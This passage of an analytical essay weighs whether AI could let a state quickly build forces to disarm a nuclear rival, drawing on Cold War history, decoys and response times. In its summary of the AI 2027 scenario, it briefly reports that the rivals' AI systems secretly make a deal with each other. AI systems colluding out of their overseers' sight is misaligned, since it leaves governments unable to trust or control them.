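Such growth would greatly increase an attacker's supply of interceptors. Suppose a factory makes 3,000 in its first year, roughly SpaceX's satellite output in 2025, and then doubles its output every year. It would make 93,000 in five years and pass 100,000 early in the sixth. At a constant rate, reaching 100,000 would take 33 years. Rocket launches would also have to double every year, and the five years would begin only once the factory was running.

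Growth in the early years would also be slower than an annual doubling, because capable robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Binder expects that, at first, the whole economy would take several years to double its output and electricity generation would take about four. Machinery would become more expensive as investors competed for it. An attacker could give its own factories priority, but it would still depend on suppliers who were expanding from a small base.

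Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is a good reply to the concern that a few tasks will resist automation, if the bottleneck is a shortage of workers. But more workers can't shorten a necessary wait, such as a trial that has to run for a year to cover all four seasons.

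He also argues that slow adoption would only postpone the boom. Since nobody knows whether AI of the necessary quality will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error". That is fair for a forecast about the century's economy, but a few years could be all the time a nuclear rival needs to protect its forces.

Binder shows that a lead in automation could grow into a large military advantage. If two economies double every year and one starts two years earlier, the earlier one always produces four times as much as the other. Having four times as many drones and interceptors could matter a great deal, but the attacker would still have to find the rival's submarines.

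*AI 2027* describes a much faster build-up. In one of its two endings, superintelligent AI plans the economies of special zones in America and China where governments have waived the usual rules. The AI uses augmented-reality glasses to show people how to build each part of a factory. By the end of 2028, after about a year of superintelligence, the zones make a million robots a month. The scenario suggests weapons such as a few thousand underwater drones that would follow a rival's missile submarines and attack them all at once.

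The scenario assumes that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 and that investors put trillions of dollars into the zones. It doesn't estimate how long sea trials of the drones would take. Both countries arm at nearly the same time, with new interceptors and missiles that are harder to intercept, then agree to stop without either launching a disarming strike. The outcome is not reassuring, because their AI systems have secretly made a deal with each other, but it shows that a very fast industrial build-up need not favour one side.

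### How soon the clock could start

Pimpale counts his estimate of two to five years from the point when one state has a sufficient lead in AI. He assumes that its AI, which need not be superintelligent, can do most programming and almost all routine office work, and that its armed forces and their suppliers already use it as fully as they can. He allows three to five years for building missile defences, and he expects launch rates and production lines to determine how long that takes. He therefore already accepts much of what Amdahl's law implies, but his forecast is short because he thinks AI could also make production cheaper and faster.

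Pimpale expected AI to reach the necessary level in the mid-2030s. He estimated that AI in 2026 could do tasks that take a person about an hour, with 80 per cent success, and thought it would manage tasks of several days in the early 2030s. By December 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their success rate on these tasks may be below 80 per cent, but progress in software is clearly ahead of his schedule. Mechanical design and robotics have further to go, since GPT-6 Astra had trouble with products of only a few parts.

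The build-up could therefore start several years earlier than he expected, at least for the parts that are mainly software. But a sudden ability to disarm a rival also requires a lead in AI. Pimpale put America's lead over China at about seven months. If an attacker needed two years to build its force, a rival seven months behind would reach the AI level the attacker started with well before the force was ready. Pimpale thinks the lead could widen, because better AI helps build better AI and because governments may stop secrets from leaking between laboratories.

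Pruet and colleagues consider a case in which undersea sensing advances ten times as fast from 2030. The faster progress is in the science that comes before any build-up, and they suggest it might come from better superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Superconducting detectors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, but present ones work only when very cold. Detectors that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. AI is beginning to help with the search for a suitable superconductor, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough by February 2026.

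Faster science would bring the breakthrough sooner but wouldn't necessarily shorten the time needed to field it. Engineers would still have to turn the new material into reliable detectors and spread thousands of them through the ocean. But the rival could no longer assume that a method that seems 50 years away will stay out of reach for the life of its submarines, and it might have to deal with several new methods in quick succession.

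Experts disagree about whether research will speed up this much. Pruet and colleagues cite the chief executive of Microsoft, which aims to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They contrast this with a warning from Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories for longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger but say there are very few measurements of it.

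### The F-35 and the nuclear warhead

Software sometimes delays hardware that is otherwise finished, and AI could save a lot of time when it does. In July 2023 the US military stopped accepting new F-35 fighters because the software for their upgraded computers wasn't ready. Lockheed Martin kept building the jets and parked them. Deliveries resumed a year later with incomplete software that let pilots train but not fight. GAO found that the F-35s delivered in 2024 were on average 238 days late, and that the wider modernisation, which depends on the new computers, would finish at least five years later than first planned.

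AI could have searched the code for faults, written corrections and tested them on a simulator overnight. It could not have removed the whole delay, because test pilots found some faults only in flight and the new computers also arrived late.

The Pentagon required 64 simulated missions against air defences that no test range could imitate before it would approve full production of the F-35. Engineers took years to build the simulator and check it against data from real flights. The missions ended in September 2023 and approval followed in March 2024, more than four years late. AI could probably write such a simulator much faster, but aircraft would still have to fly to provide the data for checking it.

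A disarming force would need a lot of software of this kind, including programs that connect satellites, command posts and missiles. Pimpale lists software problems and poor digital models among the causes of waste in America's existing missile defences. An attacker that used AI well could avoid many of these problems.

The American laboratories that made Aires Tide in months also look after the country's warheads, with the same AI and supercomputers, but they can't change a warhead that quickly. The United States hasn't carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so its scientists rely on slow laboratory experiments to show that a changed warhead will work. Workers also have to make some parts from plutonium, which they can handle safely only in a few specialised buildings. AI can suggest a better part in an afternoon, but the limited room for workers in these buildings still restricts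 how fast they can make it.

A disarming strike could use warheads the attacker already has. Its underwater drones and interceptors would fall between the F-35's software and a warhead, because AI would help greatly with their design but factories would still have to make their pressure vessels, engines and sensors.

### Experiments, paperwork and permission

Pimpale accepts that AI can't speed up research without limit, because even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run its experiments and report the results. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that many limits lie outside the AI. For example, Generous and colleagues describe how AI found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, a search that would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate. But these were mostly computer predictions, and chemists still have to make a compound before an engineer can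 build a detector from it.

AI could ease some of these limits. It can choose the most informative experiments, as GPT-6 Astra did when it improved a stent with only 15 simulations. Robots could also run many small experiments at once. If AI becomes able to learn from fewer examples, as the AI Futures Project expects, it might recognise a new submarine after hearing it a few times.

A detector that learned quickly, from ten recordings rather than ten million, would still need the same 29 successes in a row before testers could be confident that it was 90 per cent reliable. An attacker could avoid this testing only by trusting other evidence, such as a simulation or the AI's own assurance. A leader who had seen AI solve many hard problems might well accept that assurance. Accepting it would shorten the nominal fielding time, but it wouldn't make the strike any more likely to work.

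AI could fairly easily save a lot of time on paperwork. It could write a requirement, a test plan and a budget request in a day, and find every regulation that applied. The AI Futures Project suggests that laboratories with superintelligence could even use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Faster writing can also shift the delay to reading. Generous and colleagues list assumptions that AI is overturning, including that a paper takes longer to write than to read. If contractors could produce a 5,000-page safety case overnight, officials would either spend months reading it or let another AI check it. The AI check would be quicker, but it might miss an error if both systems relied on the same mistaken figure for how far away a sensor can detect sound.

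The engineers also need access to the AI. In November 2025 Generous and colleagues wrote that American defence organisations had little ability to use the most powerful models for many of their most important needs, because they lacked suitable computers and bought new technology slowly. Aires Tide shows that the nuclear laboratories had since overcome these obstacles for at least one project. Thousands of suppliers would have to do the same before AI could speed up a whole disarming force, and a small firm that makes submarine pumps may have neither a secure network nor anyone who knows how to use the models.

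Some approvals take time because people disagree. Legislators may not want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on interceptors, and a town may not want a rocket factory. AI might find a compromise or make a persuasive case, but the opponents could use AI too. A government can override its opponents if it is frightened enough. In *AI 2027*, the two governments waive their rules after each one's AI warns it that the other is building terrifying new weapons. An attacker that removed its delays for that reason would face a rival that was already alarmed and building weapons of its own.

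## How quickly the threatened state could respond

An alarmed rival's ministries and shipyards may be as slow as the attacker's. Columbia and Sentinel, which are meant to keep the United States able to retaliate, are among the most delayed American programmes. But some protective measures take hours and others decades, so a rival's response time depends on which of them would be enough.

### Hours to days

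A state can raise its alert level almost at once. On the night of 24 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, American officials feared that Soviet troops would intervene. They met at about 10.40 pm and ordered US forces worldwide onto higher alert before midnight. Moving weapons takes longer. France normally keeps one of its four missile submarines at sea. In March 2022, about a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, French newspapers reported that it had three at sea.

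Such speed depends on years of preparation. In October 1957 the US Air Force began keeping some armed bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, but it did not have a third of its bombers at this readiness until 1960. The Soviet Union had no such routine. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) quotes Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who called the Soviet bombers "sitting ducks" and concluded in 1960 that crews needed six to eight hours just to load them.

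In a crisis, the threatened state could also attack the satellites searching for its launchers. China destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in 2007, as did India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that such attacks would be provocative but could open gaps in coverage for launchers to move through. The attacks would work better against a dozen large satellites than against thousands of small ones.

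Since a rival can't stay on high alert for years, the alert mainly protects it while it prepares something more lasting.

### Months

Decoys are among the fastest of the lasting measures. Ukraine received its first HIMARS rocket launchers from the United States in June 2022. By the end of August it was also using wooden copies, and Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that these had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Lalwani also suggests covering roads with netting. At sea, a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A state can do all of this without AI as good as the attacker's.

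A threatened state can undo much of an attacker's work by changing its mobile missiles' routes and hiding places, which makes part of the attacker's map of their movements useless. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its SS-25 mobile missile, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons, with the aim of being able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them. Long and Green explain that this depended on mapping, over a long period, where the launchers went and which roads could carry them.

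Crews can also stop using radios. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missile crews apparently took their orders by landline and courier, which gave American listeners little to intercept. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against the launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green caution against reading too much into this case, since the United States hadn't mapped the Scud force beforehand and wasn't using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that a nuclear state would rely on couriers, because orders could arrive too late.

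Another option is to let commanders launch without an order from the national leader. A leader could authorise this in an afternoon, but working out the rules takes longer. President Eisenhower approved this in principle for American commanders in May 1957, but officials did not send out detailed instructions until late 1959.

### Years

Larger arsenals take years to build. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020, more than 500 in 2023 and just over 600 at the end of 2024. It expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. By these estimates, China roughly tripled its stockpile in about four years, though it took longer to fill its new silos with missiles.

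Pimpale thinks defenders could build tunnels fairly quickly. That seems right for a few shelters beside existing patrol roads, but a national network is a much larger job. In 2009, Chinese military media described about 5,000 kilometres of tunnels that the country's missile force had been digging since the mid-1990s.

Quieter submarines take even longer to field. A navy can replace a noisy pump during a refit, but a much quieter design usually requires a new class of submarine. If a threatened state knew it was in danger, it would do better to start with decoys and dispersal while it built the defenses that take longer.

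### What a rival would notice

A state can't easily hide a large missile shield. Its legislature has to approve the money, its factories have to hire workers, and other countries can track the shield's satellites from the ground. The United States announced Golden Dome years before it expected to have a working system. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that even the official three-year schedule would give a rival more than enough time to add warheads or sabotage the project.

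It is harder to tell how well the equipment works. From the 1950s, the US Navy laid SOSUS, its network of underwater microphones, under cover of oceanographic research. It later disguised how it used information from the network so that Soviet officers would not learn the microphones' locations or range. An outsider who sees a cable-laying ship today would have the same difficulty.

A software advance may produce no visible sign until someone uses it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, say the United States kept it secret because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. The Soviet Union may have fixed them in the mid-1980s,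 after its allies' spies had discovered the programme.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long conclude that states are more willing to reveal a secret ability that a rival might struggle to counter. A rival is therefore least likely to learn about the abilities it could counter most quickly. It might need only a few weeks to respond to a flaw in its communications network, but years could pass before it learned of the flaw.

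States also respond to dangers that don't exist. In the 1970s many American analysts feared that new Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most of America's silos. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B encouraged this view, and US intelligence came to describe the Soviet aim as being able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet records to argue that American estimates had greatly exaggerated the missiles' accuracy. Reacting to every worrying estimate will be expensive and frighten rivals, but a state may act too late if it waits for certainty.

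### American superiority in the 1950s

The United States may have been able to disarm the Soviet Union for part of the early Cold War. American intelligence knew much more about Soviet air bases than many experts at the time realised. Those experts thought disarming the Soviet Union was impossible because they assumed that a closed society could hide its bases. After the Second World War, the United States questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, in a project called Wringer. Spy planes and then the Corona satellites added more locations.

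Long and Green summarise a dispute among historians about how long the advantage lasted. Richard Betts argues that after the American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, the United States could never have prevented serious retaliation. Daryl Press thinks any such ability ended by the early 1960s. Marc Trachtenberg and Francis Gavin find that President Kennedy's administration believed it had an edge until shortly before his death in November 1963. These accounts imply durations ranging from four years to well over a decade.

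The Soviet Union was slow to make its nuclear forces less vulnerable, partly because it was recovering from a devastating war and had to develop bombs, bombers and missiles at the same time. Its first intercontinental missiles stood on open pads and took hours to prepare. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also relied on secrecy and exaggerated how many missiles he had, until photographs from US Corona satellites revealed the exaggeration. The Soviet force then grew quickly, from a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 to more than 1,000 in 1969. The country put most of them in hardened silos and learned to launch them within minutes in a crisis.

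American leaders had several reasons not to attack. During the US nuclear monopoly, they had few bombs. Winter-Levy adds that they doubted the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack and did not want to start another war. Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in the mid-1950s. Kennedy had officials draft a plan for a first strike, but in September 1961 his military advisers told him that some Soviet weapons would probably reach the United States even if it struck first. Western Europe was in even greater danger because hundreds of shorter-range Soviet weapons could reach it.

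This restraint is reassuring about those particular leaders, but they could also wait because they expected the Soviet threat to remain manageable for some years.

### Tracking Soviet submarines

The second window was narrower but lasted longer. Soviet missile submarines of the 1960s had short-range missiles, so they had to sail far into the Atlantic to threaten most American targets. On the way they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where SOSUS, the American network of seabed hydrophones, could detect them from hundreds of miles away. An American attack submarine would then find the Soviet submarine and follow it, sometimes for the Soviet boat's whole patrol.

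The U.S. advantage was greatest in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It began to shrink in 1973, when the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet Union. Much quieter Soviet attack submarines appeared at the end of the 1970s. The United States therefore had about ten years in which Soviet submarines were easy to track, and nearly twenty in which its own were much quieter than theirs.

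Secrecy explains some of the Soviet delay. Green and Long say American leaders hid their success at trailing Soviet submarines because they feared the Soviet Union would make them quieter. The Soviets did have clues. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the submarines they were trailing. Better evidence came from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold secrets to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985.

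Even with the help of Walker's spying, the Soviet navy needed about another decade to produce quiet submarines. These required precisely made parts from hundreds of suppliers, and the navy could not simply command the powerful ministries that owned the shipyards. Soviet leaders also gave priority to land-based missiles. American naval engineers had expected much quieter Soviet submarines since the early 1960s, but these had still not appeared by 1976. The Delta class arrived sooner because the Soviet Union had started work on the submarine's longer-range missile before Walker began spying. An existing modernisation programme can thus protect a state against a danger it does not yet understand.

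The United States adapted too. It built ships that towed long lines of microphones near Soviet waters, and its submarines tried to pick up the Deltas as they left port. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, describe how the US Navy of the 1980s planned to threaten these boats to pressure Moscow during a crisis or early in a war. According to Green and Long, the United States took years to recover part of its earlier tracking ability.

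Much of the evidence on tracking is still secret. In *Article Review 41* (Ross, 2015), a largely favourable review of Long and Green's work, Ross expects critics to object to its frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have". But even perfect tracking would not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which by the 1970s had well over 1,000 missiles in silos. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 American study that found the new MX missile might, on generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States eventually deployed only 50 MX missiles with ten warheads each, about one warhead for every three silos. The most obvious reason no strike followed is that enough Soviet missiles would have survived, or been launched on warning, to destroy the United States.

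### Three illustrative cases

A window opens if the fielding time is shorter than the warning lag and response time combined. The table applies this to three kinds of build-up, using illustrative numbers and counting years from the technical breakthrough. One column assumes that decoys and dispersal, which take one year, are enough to protect the rival. The other assumes that the rival needs new submarines or many more missiles, which take six years.

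| Build-up | Fielding time | Warning lag | Rival needs one year | Rival needs six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible hardware | 10 years | 1 year | Safe in year 2; no window | Safe in year 7; no window |
| Hardware, accelerated by AI | 3 years | 6 months | Safe after 1.5 years; no window | Safe after 6.5 years; window of 3.5 years |
| Hidden software advance | 1 year | 3 years | Safe in year 4; window of 3 years | Safe in year 9; window of 8 years |

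Slow adoption protects the rival in the first case. Even if the rival needed new submarines, it could lose another three years to budget disputes and still be ready in time.

The AI-accelerated build-up is dangerous only if the quick measures fail. The rival can also use AI. If AI cut the rival's response time from six years to three, the rival would be safe after 3.5 years and its window of vulnerability would shrink to six months. To close the window completely, the rival would have to respond within 2.5 years.

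A hidden software advance opens a window in both columns, because the attacker is ready two years before the rival notices anything. Only protection that the rival already had would help. Britain, for example, has kept at least one missile submarine at sea at all times since 1969, so it doesn't need a warning to send one. Such protection is expensive, since Britain maintains four submarines to keep one on patrol. It also has to work against the new software, which might let the attacker find submarines at sea.

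### The race between hiding and finding

The table holds only if protection keeps working once the rival has it. Pimpale expects the attacker to find ways around each new countermeasure, and to do so faster with better AI. He accepts that building more missiles and silos would help in the short term. But earlier arms races ended when both sides found them too expensive, whereas AI would reduce the leader's costs more than its rival's.

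Winter-Levy replies that the defender often has the easier task. If a rival has 100 mobile launchers and 900 convincing decoys, an attacker that can't tell them apart has 1,000 targets. Using two warheads on each would take 2,000, more than the roughly 1,700 strategic warheads the United States had deployed in 2025. Even software that recognised 95 per cent of the real launchers would mistake five of them for decoys.

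But convincing decoys may be expensive. An SS-25 mobile missile launcher weighed more than 100 tons and travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, guards and a field kitchen. An inflatable truck might look real in one satellite picture, but software could probably identify it as a decoy from three months of pictures that showed no refuelling. As detection improves, the rival has to copy more of the convoy's behaviour, so hiding loses some of its cost advantage.

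The pace of the competition also depends on how quickly each side can learn. If the rival changes its patrol routes every four months and analysts need six months to work out the new ones, the analysts never catch up. If AI cuts their work to one month, they have a good map for three months out of every four. But AI can't learn routes that the launchers have not yet driven, so a rival that moves rarely and unpredictably can slow even a very capable system. Lalwani cites Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, who argues that defenders could use AI to plan better deceptions.

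At least at present prices, a threatened state could add missiles for less than its rival would spend on the space-based interceptors needed to stop them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. If a threatened state could add such a missile for $50 million and fire it from the same area at the same time as its others, each extra interceptor would have to cost less than about $31,000 for the United States to match that spending. AI and cheap rockets could reduce the price greatly, but $31,000 is a demanding target for a spacecraft that has to hit a missile.

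According to the essay, the outcome would probably differ between countries. China has its own AI industry and could probably improve its forces quickly enough to keep an attacker uncertain. Russia has a larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its weapons might only give it more time. This distinction seems more useful than a general claim about attackers and defenders. Russia could still string netting over a road without advanced AI, but it would be in much more trouble if its safety depended on designing a quieter submarine in three years.

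The threatened state could also slow the attacker down. Pimpale thinks a campaign of cyber sabotage against the attacker's AI projects might delay them by several months, and that stealing the attacker's methods could narrow the gap. Sabotage would have to come early, because disrupting the next training run does little to protect the threatened state once the attacker has a trained model and the weapons it helped to design.

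### Accidents and false alarms

Responding quickly can be dangerous. Winter-Levy points out that launchers that drive faster crash more often. Crews who use their radios less are harder to find, but it is also more difficult to stop them if an order was a mistake. Giving junior commanders the authority to launch makes retaliation more certain, but it also means more people could start a war by misreading events.

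Fear of a surprise attack can distort how a state reads its warnings. In 1981, according to IDA, an American defence research institute, the Soviet Union began an intelligence effort that filled its VRYAN system with worthless reports. Two years later, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so.

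Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states with less confidence in their second-strike capability are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that fears losing its missiles within ten minutes may want software to detect an attack and speed up the response. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. A future officer in his position might trust the software more than his own judgement, even though nobody could have tested it on a real attack.

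Dispersing forces in a hurry can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Long and Green warn that an attacker who sees a rival moving its weapons may think its opportunity is about to disappear. If the rival needs three days to disperse its launchers and the attacker notices on the first, the attacker has two days to strike while many of them are still easy to hit. A rival can reduce this danger by routinely moving a few launchers at a time before any crisis.
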